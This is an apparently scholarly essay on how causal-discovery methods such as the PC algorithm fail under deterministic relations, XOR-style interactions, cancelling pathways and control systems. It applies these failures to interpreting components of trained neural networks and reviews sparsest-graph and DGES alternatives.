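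Mabrouk, Gonzales and colleagues likewise report in *An Efficient Bayesian Network Structure Learning Algorithm* that standard methods miss many dependences when some variables determine others. They consider this a serious problem in applications such as nuclear safety.

### Glymour's two conditions

In 2007 Glymour identified two situations in which determinism creates an independence that the graph does not imply. In Li and colleagues' restatement, two variables $X$ and $Y$ are independent given a set $S$ that does not d-separate them, and at least one of the following holds:

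- $S$ determines $X$ or $Y$.
- $S$ determines some other set $S'$, and $S'$ does d-separate $X$ from $Y$.

In their example of the first condition, $V_3$ is the sum of $V_1$ and $V_2$, and both $V_2$ and $V_3$ cause a noisy variable $V_4$. Given $V_1$ and $V_2$, $V_3$ is constant, so it is independent of $V_4$ despite the arrow from $V_3$ to $V_4$. The deterministic chain above is a simpler instance.

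For the second condition, $V_1$ determines $V_2$, and $V_2$ causes both $V_3$ and $V_4$, which each have their own noise. $V_3$ and $V_4$ are independent given $V_2$, as the graph implies. But fixing $V_1$ also fixes $V_2$, so $V_3$ and $V_4$ are independent given $V_1$ too. D-separation does not imply this second independence, because $V_1$ is not on the path between $V_3$ and $V_4$.

This second independence can reverse arrows, even though $V_3$ and $V_4$ have no edge between them. Suppose a modified algorithm avoids the first problem and keeps the edges from $V_2$ to $V_3$ and $V_4$. If it tests $V_3$ and $V_4$ given $V_1$ first, it will record $V_1$ as the separating set. Because that set leaves out $V_2$, the orientation step makes $V_2$ a collider, with its two effects as its causes.

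Glymour replaces causal faithfulness with a weaker assumption, that these two conditions are the only exceptions. Under this assumption, a researcher can infer that an edge is missing only after checking that the conditioning set doesn't determine either end of the edge or any other variable that would separate the two ends.

### D-separation

The d-separation rule does not account for which variables lack noise. Geiger and colleagues extended it to graphs that mark these variables, and called the extension D-separation, with a capital D. Shachter's *Bayes-Ball* sets out the procedure. It starts with the conditioning set $K$, adds every noiseless variable whose parents are all in the set, and repeats until nothing is left to add. The result, $F_K$, contains everything that $K$ determines through the arrows. The ordinary rule for blocking paths then applies, except that any non-collider in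 $F_K$ blocks a path, even if it is not in $K$. An endpoint in $F_K$ also blocks the path, so a variable in $F_K$ is independent of everything else given $K$.

These extra independencies are useful to someone who already knows the graph. *Exploiting Functional Dependencies in Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (Wellman, 2013) uses a graph with the same arrows as Li and colleagues' second example, in which $z$ leads to $w$, and $w$ causes $x$ and $y$. If $w$ is noisy, someone who knows $z$ can still learn more about $w$, and therefore about $y$, from $x$. If $z$ fixes $w$, anyone predicting $y$ from $z$ can ignore $x$. However, $x$ can still be useful for other purposes, or as evidence about $y$ to someone who doesn't know $z$.

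Capital-D separation gives the independencies that hold for every choice of functions and noise on the marked graph, but a particular function can add more. For example, adjusted income also determines income because the function relating them is reversible. Capital-D separation leaves this out because it follows determination only in the direction of the arrows. Glymour's first condition covers determination in either direction.

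### What happens in a layered network

In the earlier network with two hidden layers, $L_1$ and $L_2$, if the conditioning set is the whole input, then $F_K$ contains the entire network. Every activation is then constant, so any two activations are conditionally independent, whatever the weights are. Because this result is the same for every possible network, testing for independence provides no evidence about this one.

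Conditioning on the whole of $L_1$ also fixes every later layer, because $L_1$ is the only route from the input to those layers. In a transformer, conditioning on the residual stream at a given layer fixes the later layers if it includes every position they can attend to. Conditioning on one attention head's output does not, because information can reach the later layers by other paths.

Recorded data can make the problem worse. If no two inputs in the dataset produce the same activations in some layer, that layer's activations identify the input, so within the dataset they determine the activations of every other layer, including earlier ones.

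Controlling for the prompt in a deterministic network removes any correlation between a neuron and the output, whether or not the neuron affects the output, because the prompt is the only source of variation. A researcher might still control for it because, in a medical study, controlling for more common causes usually makes a surviving association more credible.

Treating each layer as a single variable helps when two neurons in the layer duplicate each other. Ninad and colleagues give a similar example, in which the two components of a vector that affects an outcome are deterministically related. The PC algorithm leaves the vector unconnected to the outcome when it tests the components separately, but keeps the edge when it tests the vector as one variable. Grouping does not help with the relations between layers, which remain deterministic.

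In the running network, $x$ determines $A$, $C$, $D$, $E$ and $F$, while the output $y$ also depends on $u$. Given $x$, all five components are therefore independent of $y$. Without conditioning, all five are correlated with $y$, because each varies with $x$. All five therefore look irrelevant if the researcher conditions on $x$, and relevant otherwise. Neither result distinguishes $A$, whose direct contribution is cancelled by $C$, from $F$, which contributes nothing on these inputs.

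The full PC algorithm deletes more edges. Each of $x$, $A$, $C$, $D$, $E$ and $F$ takes one value when $x = +1$ and another when $x = -1$, so any one of them determines the other five. Every edge among these six variables, and every edge from them to $y$, has some conditioning set that removes it, so only the edge between $u$ and $y$ remains.

Many implementations save time by conditioning only on variables that are still connected to one of the two variables being tested. The result then depends on the order of the tests, because the last component tested has no connected duplicate left to condition on and so keeps its edge to the output. This component is $F$ if the program takes the variables in the order $x$, $A$, $C$, $D$, $E$, $F$, $y$.

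### Relations that are nearly deterministic

A little noise solves the problem in principle, since $Y$ then varies slightly even when $X$ is fixed, and that variation carries through to $Z$. In practice, the researcher has to be able to detect it. The *PCD* entry in the manual for Tetrad, a causal discovery program, therefore treats exact and almost exact relations together. Its examples include sums, ratios and duplicates.

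The size of the difficulty is easy to work out for a linear chain. Let $X$, $N$ and $M$ be independent with variance 1, and let

$$Y := X + \varepsilon N, \qquad Z := Y + M$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the correlation between $Y$ and $Z$ is about 0.7, which nobody would miss. Holding $X$ fixed leaves only $\varepsilon N$ of the variation in $Y$, and the correlation that remains is

$$\rho_{YZ \mid X} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}} \approx \varepsilon$$

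A standard test at the 5 per cent level detects a correlation only if it exceeds roughly $2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recordings. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the test needs about 40,000 recordings for an even chance of keeping the edge from $Y$ to $Z$. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples that number.

To guarantee results from finite data, statisticians replace causal faithfulness with strong faithfulness. This is the assumption that every partial correlation which the graph does not force to zero exceeds some threshold $\lambda$ in size. (A partial correlation is the correlation that remains after holding other variables fixed.) *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) gives the threshold for the PC algorithm with $p$ variables as roughly

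$$\lambda \simeq \sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}$$

This assumption is demanding because a graph implies many partial correlations, and every nonzero one must exceed the threshold in magnitude. According to *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects Under The k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, it "may be false with high probability in many domains". *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* cites a result for large systems in which the number of variables may have to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of samples. This result describes growth rates rather than a fixed limit, but the natural logarithm of a billion is only about 21, and a single layer of a language model can have thousands of neurons.

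A deterministic network has no internal noise, so the small variation left after conditioning must come from variables the researcher did not condition on. Suppose an activation is the sum of 1,000 independent inputs with equal variance. Conditioning on 999 of them leaves a thousandth of its variance, or about 3 per cent of its standard deviation. As the researcher conditions on more of the inputs, the dependence weakens and a test becomes more likely to miss it.

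Small dependences can also cause undetected errors. Faltenbacher and colleagues describe a chain $X \to Y \to Z$ in which each variable is 0.2 times the previous one plus noise. The correlation between $X$ and $Z$ is about 0.04, which a standard test on 1,000 observations will usually miss. The algorithm then deletes the edge between $X$ and $Z$ without conditioning on anything. Because the separating set is empty and so excludes $Y$, the algorithm makes $Y$ a collider. The resulting graph wrongly shows $Z$ as a cause of $Y$, yet it is consistent with every test the algorithm ran.

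### XOR: dependence that no pair reveals

The failures so far come from conditioning on too much. Conditioning on too little also causes trouble with the exclusive-or function (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Let $X$ and $Z$ be independent fair coins and let $Y = X \oplus Z$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. $Y$ equals $Z$ when $X = 0$ and the opposite of $Z$ when $X = 1$, so it is 1 half the time in either case. $Y$ is therefore independent of $X$ alone and, by symmetry, of $Z$ alone, even though flipping either coin always flips $Y$.

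The PC algorithm deletes all three edges in its first round. Testing $X$ and $Y$ given $Z$ would have shown that each determines the other, but the algorithm never tests a pair again after deleting their edge.

Determinism is not needed here. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, add a third, biased coin that flips the output with some probability below one half, and every pair remains independent. They also describe a version with continuous values, in which the signs of two normally distributed inputs jointly decide the sign of the output. (The rats with the hidden trait were another case, because multiplying values of $+1$ and $-1$ is XOR in a different notation.)

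The exact independence requires fair coins. If $Z = 1$ with probability $q$, then $Y = 1$ with probability $q$ when $X = 0$ and $1 - q$ when $X = 1$. With $q = 0.6$, these probabilities differ by 0.2, and a pairwise test will detect the dependence given enough data. In Shachter's example, a contest awards a prize if two coins match, and one coin is uninformative about the prize only if both are fair.

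Researchers who study language models can accidentally hide a dependence from independence tests by balancing their prompts. Suppose a neuron responds when the subject and verb of a sentence disagree in number. An experimenter tests it on prompts in which singular and plural subjects are equally common and each is paired equally often with singular and plural verbs. The neuron's activation is then independent of the subject's number and of the verb's number, each taken alone, although it depends on both. This would not be true on ordinary text, where most verbs agree with their subjects.

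Testing three variables together reveals the dependence, but not which variable is the output. If $Y = X \oplus Z$, then $X = Y \oplus Z$ also holds. Marx and colleagues show that when three such variables look independent in pairs, the collider cannot be identified without further information. In a neural network, the wiring usually provides that information.

The parity of ten fair coins, which is 1 when an odd number of them land on 1, is independent of any nine of them taken together, so a test must include all ten to detect the dependence. Checking every set of ten among 1,000 neurons for such a dependence would take about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ tests. Marx and colleagues limit their own method to interactions among three variables, and note that nobody knows how often larger interactions occur in real data.

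## When to expect effects to cancel

The failures in the previous section came from variables that fix one another exactly. Cancellation is a separate problem. It can occur in a system with plenty of noise, and it creates an independence before anyone conditions on anything. A small example has three variables:

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad X_2 := 2X_1 + N_2, \qquad X_3 := 2X_1 - X_2 + N_3$$

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. $X_1$ affects $X_3$ directly with strength 2, and through $X_2$ with strength $2 \times (-1) = -2$. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

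$$X_3 = 2N_1 - (2N_1 + N_2) + N_3 = N_3 - N_2$$

The $N_1$ terms cancel, so $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent and $\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_3) = 0$. But if an experimenter holds $X_2$ fixed at any value, raising $X_1$ by 1 raises $X_3$ by 2.

*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) gives formulas for the covariance of each pair of variables in a triangle like this one, with and without conditioning on the third variable. With these coefficients, only the unconditional covariance of $X_1$ and $X_3$ is zero. The PC algorithm therefore deletes only the edge between $X_1$ and $X_3$ and records the empty set as their separating set. Because that set does not contain $X_2$, the algorithm makes $X_2$ a collider and returns $X_1 \to X_2 \leftarrow X_3$.

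This graph is wrong about both of the arrows into $X_3$, yet it fits the data perfectly. It implies exactly one independence, and the data contain exactly that one. It even comes with equations that produce the same joint distribution, where the $M_i$ are again independent with variance 1:

$$X_1 := M_1, \qquad X_3 := \sqrt{2}\,M_3, \qquad X_2 := 2X_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}X_3 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}}\,M_2$$

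No amount of recorded data can tell the two models apart. Experiments can, but not every experiment:

| Intervention | $X_3$ in the true model | $X_3$ in the model PC returns |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $X_1$ by 1 | no change | no change |
| Raise $X_2$ by 1 | falls by 1 | no change |
| Raise $X_1$ by 1, holding $X_2$ fixed | rises by 2 | no change |

Someone who checks the algorithm's missing arrow by changing $X_1$ alone will get a null result, which will seem to confirm that the arrow is absent. The network in the running example contains the same triangle without the noise. $A$ affects $y$ directly and, with the opposite sign, through $C$.

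### Contraceptive pills and thrombosis

Hesslow raised the worry that effects might cancel in 1976, before the algorithm existed, in an article on theories that define causes by the probabilities they change. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, retell the case with the pill causing thrombosis through a clotting chemical.

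In an invented example, the pill adds 3 cases per 10,000 women through the chemical. Pregnancy adds 10 cases per 10,000 pregnant women, and the pill cuts the share of women who become pregnant from 35 to 5 per cent. The pill therefore also prevents 3 cases per 10,000 women by preventing pregnancies, so its total effect is zero.

A randomised trial in this population would correctly find that the pill makes no difference to the number of thromboses. But a woman who could not become pregnant anyway would face the full risk from the chemical and get no protection.

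### Detectable and undetectable violations

Zhang and Spirtes distinguish detectable violations of faithfulness from undetectable ones. A violation is detectable if the distribution is faithful to no graph, because a researcher who trusts the Markov condition can then conclude that faithfulness has failed. It is undetectable if the distribution is unfaithful to the true graph but faithful to another graph.

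Faithfulness can fail detectably even without competing pathways, as in an example from the philosopher Michael McDermott. A right-handed terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand, so he uses his left. The bite affects how he presses the button, and whether he presses it affects the explosion, but the bite makes no difference to the explosion. The bite and the explosion are therefore independent, both unconditionally and given which hand he used, if any. No graph that links the hand used to both the bite and the explosion implies both independences. If the hand is a collider, conditioning on it should create a dependence, and if it is not, there should be a dependence without conditioning.

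Noisy XOR is another detectable case, because its three variables are pairwise independent but jointly dependent, and no graph over them implies that pattern.

The faithfulness violation in the pill example is undetectable if the researcher records only pill use, pregnancy and thrombosis, because the data are then faithful to a graph in which pill use and thrombosis both cause pregnancy. A doctor would reject this graph, but only because of knowledge that is not in the data. If the researcher also records the clotting chemical, the violation becomes detectable. Pill use and thrombosis are then independent both unconditionally and conditional on the chemical and pregnancy together, and no graph with the remaining links implies both independences.

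According to Zhang and Spirtes, every undetectable violation of faithfulness involves cancellation between multiple connections. These violations arise in graphs with a triangle, in which three variables are all linked to one another. Recording the chemical helped because the graph then no longer contained a triangle.

In a transformer, all components share the residual stream, so each component forms a triangle with any later component at the same position and the output. The earlier component can affect the output both directly and through the later one. Recording more activations does not break the triangle, because the direct route contains only the residual stream, which also carries the other routes.

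### The measure-zero defence

The standard defence of causal faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an incredible coincidence. In a linear triangle with coefficients $a_{12}$, $a_{13}$ and $a_{23}$, the effects of $X_1$ on $X_3$ cancel only if

$$a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23} = 0$$

The possible coefficients fill a three-dimensional space, and the solutions of this equation form a surface in it. The surface has zero volume (Lebesgue measure zero), so coefficients drawn from any smooth probability distribution satisfy the equation with probability zero.

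Meek (2013), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, which first appeared in 1995, proves the corresponding result for discrete variables. For any graph, almost all the distributions that factorise along it are faithful to it. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) drops the restriction to particular families of distributions. It proves that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and that every faithful distribution has some margin around it that contains no unfaithful ones. This result concerns closeness and does not give the probability that a system is faithful.

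The defence appeals to people because it lets a researcher who finds that $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent conclude that there is no connection between them. The variables could instead be connected by effects that cancel exactly, but the researcher gives that hypothesis a prior probability of zero and gives the absence of a connection a positive one.

This reasoning fails in a trained network, because the wiring is dense and a weight that training has adjusted by small steps is hardly ever exactly zero. An absent connection then has measure zero, just as exact cancellation does, so the researcher has to compare different ways of getting a *small* total effect. Suppose the three coefficients are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Among triangles whose total effect is smaller than 0.01, about two thirds have an indirect effect larger than 0.1 that the direct effect almost exactly offsets,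 so a null result would usually be a cancellation. The proportion depends on how the weights are distributed, which the measure-zero argument does not specify, and it would be lower if most weights were close to zero.

### Near-cancellation in finite data

The defence also concerns exact zeros, while a statistical test can only show that a dependence is too small to detect. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) introduces strong faithfulness, the assumption that every dependence the graph allows exceeds some threshold $\lambda$. When $\lambda = 0$, this is essentially the ordinary assumption. With any larger $\lambda$, the parameter values that violate it form a slab with positive volume around the surface of exact cancellations.

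For linear models with normal noise and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, Uhler and colleagues prove lower bounds on the share of coefficient settings that violate strong faithfulness. The table below lists the bounds for $p$ variables, with their values for ten variables and $\lambda = 0.01$ in the last column.

| Graph | Share violating strong faithfulness is at least | 10 variables, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
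|---|---|---|
| Tree | $1 - (1-\lambda)^{p-1}$ | 9% |
| Single cycle, ignoring the arrows' directions | $1 - (1-\lambda)^{p + \binom{p-1}{2}}$ | 37% |
| One source, $p-2$ parallel intermediates, one output | $1 - (1-\lambda)^{(p-2)(2^{p-3}+1)}$ | over 99.9% |

A tree has only one path between any two variables, so effects cannot cancel. Its faithfulness violations come from weak links. The last graph is shaped like a very small neural network, with one input, a layer of eight units and one output.

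These figures are alarming for anyone who wants to recover a whole graph, since a single tiny partial correlation anywhere counts as a violation, but they overstate the danger for someone interested in one cause and one effect. With the same uniform coefficients, the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_3$ in a triangle falls below $\lambda$ in about $1.15\lambda$ of cases. With 1,000 recordings, a standard test usually misses correlations below about 0.06, so it would still miss the connection in roughly 7 per cent of triangles, including those where every route is weak.

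Collecting more data shrinks the range of nearly cancelling effects that can mislead the PC algorithm, but never eliminates it. The algorithm's answer is right in the limit of infinite data, but at any finite sample size, some faithful systems are so close to cancelling that the sample will mislead it. Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions*, conclude that researchers cannot reasonably assume away these apparent violations of faithfulness.

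Uhler and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the order of the variables can still check the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_3$ by testing whether the two are dependent given $X_2$. In the opening example they are. Someone studying a neural network does know the order, but the test needs recordings in which $X_1$ varies while $X_2$ stays the same. In the running network $C$ always equals $-A$, so no recording shows $A$ changing while $C$ stays fixed, and an experimenter has to create that combination.

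### Parameters that selection has tuned

Another objection to the measure-zero defence is that nobody draws the parameters at random. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares cancelling systems to rational numbers. The rationals also have measure zero among the real numbers, so a number drawn at random from a continuous range is practically certain to be irrational. Yet people encounter rational numbers all the time, because they don't get their numbers by random draws.

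Andersen argues that evolution favours balanced parameters. Her example is sea slugs in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides and seasons. Salty water affects the ion balance in a slug's muscle cells in several ways. The slug can seal its mantle against the water, and two kinds of ion pump together keep the ion concentrations in its cells steady. As a result, internal and external salinity are independent over the range in which the slugs live, even though external salinity affects internal salinity.

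Even if the strengths of these mechanisms started out random, slugs with badly matched pumps would have died of ion imbalance, and the survivors would disproportionately be those whose mechanisms balanced. A biologist who studies the survivors is sampling from a population that selection has pushed towards strengths at which the effects cancel.

Andersen argues that the slugs also violate stability, the stronger condition that Galles and Pearl rely on. Physicists and economists might perturb a system to find out whether its effects cancel only by coincidence, but this would not expose the cancellation in the slug, because the slug responds to a perturbation by restoring the balance.

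Zhang and Spirtes accept that violations are likely in self-regulating systems. In their thermostat example, whether the furnace is on now makes no difference to the temperature far enough in the future. They show that this violation is detectable. Andersen replies that the biological mechanisms are more complicated than a thermostat and that their graphs may contain no similar clue to a violation.

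She adds that a system need not balance exactly to cause trouble. If a process recovers from a disturbance in 50 milliseconds and the instrument takes a reading every 500, every reading will come after the recovery. A researcher who knew the causal graph could choose a faster instrument or a better intervention, but the graph is what the researcher is trying to find. (This particular excuse is not available for neural networks, where every intermediate step is open to inspection.)

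A defender of faithfulness might answer that some process must have tuned the parameters. If selection coordinated the two routes, it is a common cause of their strengths, and the cancellation is no coincidence in a larger model that includes it. For a neural network, the larger model would include the training run as well as the trained weights. This seems right, but it is little help to someone with one trained network. They have only one outcome of the training run, and no one can infer a variable's effects from a single recorded value.

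### Control systems

The thermostat belongs to a large class of devices that hold a quantity steady against outside influences. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that such control systems violate faithfulness because of what they do, and that no tuning is involved. His simplest example has two equations:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k(R - P), \qquad P = O + D$$

$P$ is the controlled quantity, such as a room's temperature, and $R$ is its target. $D$ is the disturbance, such as the weather, and $O$ is the controller's output, such as the heating. The output rises while $P$ is below target and falls while $P$ is above it. Kennaway simulated 1,000 seconds with $k = 100$, a target of zero and a disturbance that varied randomly on a timescale of about a second.

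| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $O$ and $P$ | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| $P$ and $D$ | yes, from $D$ to $P$ | 0.043 |
| $O$ and $D$ | no | −0.999 |

For runs of this length, Kennaway counts any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, the directly linked variables are uncorrelated. The weather and the heating are almost perfectly correlated, even though the weather affects the heating only through the room's temperature, which is correlated with neither.

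The pattern does not depend on the choice of $k$. With the target at zero, the first equation makes $P$ proportional to the rate of change of $O$. A quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change over a long period, because

$$\int_a^b O\,\frac{dO}{dt}\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[O(b)^2 - O(a)^2\right]$$

and the right side stays small however long the run. So $O$ and $P$ are uncorrelated for any $k$. Combined with $P = O + D$, this fixes the other two correlations. Write $r$ for the standard deviation of $P$ divided by that of $D$. The correlation of $P$ with $D$ is then $r$, and that of $O$ with $D$ is $-\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. In Kennaway's run the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the controlled quantity, so $r = 1/23.2 = 0.043$ and $-\sqrt{1-r^2} = -0.999$, matching the table.

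In the three-variable example, by contrast, changing a coefficient from 2 to 2.1 is enough to break the independence. With the controller, a larger $k$ improves control and reduces $r$, which brings the correlations closer to the misleading pattern, and collecting more data only adds to the apparent evidence for that pattern.

Kennaway also describes the Test for the Controlled Variable, a way to use a missing effect as evidence of a controller. An experimenter applies a disturbance that ought to move some quantity through a visible mechanism. If the quantity barely moves, the experimenter has reason to suspect a controller and look for something else that changed in the opposite direction. Similarly, a null result from a network component with a strong direct connection to the output is a reason to look at what changed downstream.

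The analogy is limited because a controller needs a feedback loop and a forward pass has none, but a stack of layers can imitate one. If each layer adds $\kappa(R - z)$ to the residual stream $z$, where $R$ is the value $z$ should have, it removes a fraction $\kappa$ of the remaining error. With $\kappa = 0.2$, ten layers reduce an error to about 11 per cent of its original size. This works only if the later layers can compute $R$ from other information.

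### Effects that average out

*When Dependence Disappears* (2026) describes another way for dependence to vanish without fine-tuning. In many nonlinear systems, one variable's effect on another changes with the state of the system. In the paper's toy example, predator abundance affects prey growth in opposite ways, depending on whether the ecosystem is collapsing or recovering. If the system spends equal time in each phase, predator abundance and prey growth may look almost independent in the pooled data.

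More generally, let $Y_{t+1} = f(X_t, S_t)$, where $S_t$ is the hidden state. The relation that an observer sees is an average over states:

$$P(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t) = \int P(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t, S_t = s)\, d\mu(s)$$

where $\mu$ gives the share of time that the system spends in each state. In a linear model $Y = aX + \varepsilon$, the effect of $X$ is $a$ everywhere, so there is nothing to average out. In a nonlinear system it can be positive in some states and negative in others. The paper calls the result "effective independence": a real connection with a dependence too weak to detect in a realistic sample.

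The mechanism is plausible, but the claim that it needs no fine-tuning is too strong. Suppose $Y = SX$, where $S$ is $+1$ for a share $q$ of the time and $-1$ otherwise, independently of $X$. If $X$ has mean zero, its correlation with $Y$ is $2q - 1$. This is zero at $q = 0.5$ but 0.1 at $q = 0.55$, which a test on 400 independent observations would detect about half the time. So the time spent at $S = +1$ and at $S = -1$ still has to balance to within a few percentage points. The paper suggests that the geometry of a system's dynamics can produce this balance, and concludes that near-violations may be fairly common, but it offers no measurements of how common they are.

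It also proves that in deterministic systems that mix thoroughly, as ink does in stirred water, the present value of one variable becomes independent of the value of another far enough in the future. Determinism therefore does not guarantee visible dependence, but the theorem concerns long delays rather than opposing effects.

In a neural network, recording the effect on each input before averaging reveals effects that cancel across inputs, but not effects that cancel across routes on every input, as in the three-variable example.

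### Does training select for cancellation?

Training, like evolution, tunes parameters by their results. A training algorithm measures the error in a network's output and adjusts every weight to reduce it. If the output should not depend on some property of the input, training directly penalises only the property's total effect, which can be zero even when its effects along individual pathways are not.

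The linear triangle shows how training can produce cancellation. Let $X_1$ carry a property that the output $X_3$ should ignore, and let the error be the square of the total effect, $(a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23})^2$. Suppose training starts at $a_{12} = a_{23} = 1$ and $a_{13} = 0$, so that the property affects the output only through $X_2$. Gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the error, and stops at $a_{12} = a_{23} \approx 0.65$ and $a_{13} \approx -0.43$. Training has weakened the indirect effect to about $+0.43$ and created a direct effect that cancels it. The final weights lie exactly on the surface where the total effect is zero, which a random draw of the weights would hit with probability zero.

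Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training procedures include, can discourage cancellation. Two routes that cancel add to the penalty without changing the output, so in this triangle weight decay would slowly shrink both. In a real network the same weights may serve other purposes, which would keep them from shrinking. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, discourages cancellation more directly. Whenever it switches off $X_2$, nothing cancels the direct effect on the output, and the error rises. But dropout also encourages redundancy, which may itself produce misleading null results.

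The comparison with sea slugs also needs care. The slugs evolved in water whose salinity kept changing, so selection rewarded the ability to withstand those changes. A network in training meets many different inputs, but training doesn't remove its components unless the procedure includes something like dropout. Without such a procedure, training directly rewards insensitivity to irrelevant differences between inputs, but not the ability to withstand ablation. That ability can still arise as a by-product. If training has made $C$ offset changes in $A$ caused by the input, $C$ will also offset changes made by an experimenter, at least for values of $A$ in the usual range.

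The case that training selects for cancellation is still indirect. The slugs are evidence about evolved organisms, and Kennaway's correlations come from a controller whose equations he chose. The triangle shows that gradient descent can produce cancellation, but not how often it does so in a network with billions of weights. Direct evidence would come from measuring the same components before and after training. If training selects for cancellation, the share of components with a large direct effect and a total effect near zero should rise by more than weight growth alone would produce.

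Researchers have measured compensation in trained language models. This evidence is relevant, but it does not show that training selected for compensation, because a network may offset the loss of a component without such selection. For instance, removing a component that added to the size of the residual stream shrinks the divisor in the final normalisation step, which makes every remaining contribution larger regardless of what training rewarded.

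## Methods for recorded data that tolerate these failures

Several methods for analysing recorded data rely on an assumption weaker than causal faithfulness. Some can handle deterministic relations, some can handle XOR, and a few can handle certain kinds of cancellation. Almost all of them still fail when one variable alone determines another, which happens constantly in a neural network because each layer determines the next.

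### Choosing the sparsest graph

A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independencies, so it satisfies the Markov condition whatever the data. Removing arrows makes it imply more independencies, until it implies one that the data contradict. The sparsest Markov representation (SMR) assumption is that the true graph $G$ has the fewest arrows the data allow. More exactly, for every graph $G'$ that satisfies the Markov condition and is not equivalent to $G$ (does not imply the same independencies),

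$$|G'| > |G|$$

where $|G|$ is the number of arrows. *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations* (2013) introduced the assumption and proves that it is strictly weaker than a restricted form of faithfulness. A tie breaks it. As *Greedy Relaxations of the Sparsest Permutation Algorithm* (2022) spells out, all the sparsest graphs must be equivalent to the true one.

A program can search for the sparsest graph by giving each candidate a score that rewards fit and penalizes each arrow. An exact search is guaranteed to find the best-scoring graph, but it needs shortcuts because ten variables already allow about $4 \times 10^{18}$ acyclic graphs. Li and colleagues extend a result for linear models to nonlinear ones. They prove that, with unlimited data and some mild conditions, exact search returns the true graph or an equivalent one if and only if the SMR assumption holds.

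Exact search avoids the PC algorithm's worst flaw, which is that it permanently deletes an arrow after a single test. But it fails on the three-variable cancellation. The true graph has three arrows, while the wrong graph $X_1 \to X_2 \leftarrow X_3$ satisfies the Markov condition with two. Exact search therefore returns the wrong graph, and does so more reliably with more data.

The sparsest-graph rule can work when the cancelling routes are longer. If the researcher in the contraceptive pill example also records the clotting chemical, each of the pill's two routes to thrombosis has its own recorded intermediate. *Weakening faithfulness* (Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer, 2016) analyses a graph of this shape. The PC algorithm finds the right links but turns both intermediates into colliders. The sparsest-graph rule selects the true graph here because it has four arrows, one fewer than the rival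 graph the paper describes.

It does less well on another of their examples, in which $V_1$ affects $V_4$ both directly and along the chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3 \to V_4$, and the two effects cancel. The true graph has four arrows. The graph with arrows $V_1 \to V_3$, $V_4 \to V_3$, $V_1 \to V_2$ and $V_3 \to V_2$ also has four and satisfies the Markov condition, but it has no arrow between $V_1$ and $V_4$.

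The deterministic chain, where $Y = f(X)$ and $Z$ is a noisy effect of $Y$, also produces a tie between two graphs. $X - Y - Z$ implies that $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$, and $Y - X - Z$ implies that $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $X$. Both independencies hold, and both graphs have two links. This result is better than leaving $Z$ unconnected, but the graphs differ on whether $Y$ directly affects $Z$.

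A score that counts parameters instead of arrows might break the tie. In the earlier example, $X$ had four values and $Y$ had two, so predicting $Z$ from $Y$ takes fewer parameters than predicting it from $X$. But the recordings would look the same if $Z$'s equation used $X$ directly and depended only on whether $X$ was at least 3.

With XOR, any of the three variables could be the collider, so three graphs tie with two arrows each. A greedy search, which starts with no arrows and adds one at a time, finds none of these graphs because no single arrow improves the score.

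In the running network, many graphs can tie for sparsest. Suppose a researcher records $x$, the five components and $y$, but not $u$. Each of these seven variables determines $x$ (the output $y$ is even when $x = +1$ and odd when $x = -1$), so the other six are independent of one another given any one of them. Every way of joining the seven into a tree without colliders satisfies the Markov condition with six links, and no graph with fewer links does. There are $7^5 = 16{,}807$ such trees, and the true graph, which has ten arrows, is not among them. Some of the trees link $A$ to $y$ and others don't, and the same is true of $F$.

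### DGES

Exact search becomes slow as the number of variables grows. Li and colleagues therefore designed Determinism-aware Greedy Equivalent Search (DGES), which uses exact search only where deterministic relations make it necessary.

1. Find the deterministic clusters. A minimal cluster is a smallest set of variables in which the others fix one, such as height, weight and body mass index (BMI). The program predicts each variable from sets of others and looks for predictions that leave a variance below 0.001.
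2. Run a greedy search on all the variables, adding arrows one at a time and then deleting those that do not help. If the conditioning set fixes either end of an arrow, the program ignores the resulting independence and keeps the arrow. The graph ends up with too many arrows.
3. Run an exact search on the clusters and their neighbours to remove the surplus.

In one of their examples, $V_2$, $V_3$ and $V_4$ together determine $V_1$, and a noisy variable $V_6$ has $V_3$ and $V_4$ as its causes. Greedy search may give $V_6$ three causes, $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_4$, because $V_1$ carries information about $V_3$. The exact search then finds that $V_3$ and $V_4$ are enough.

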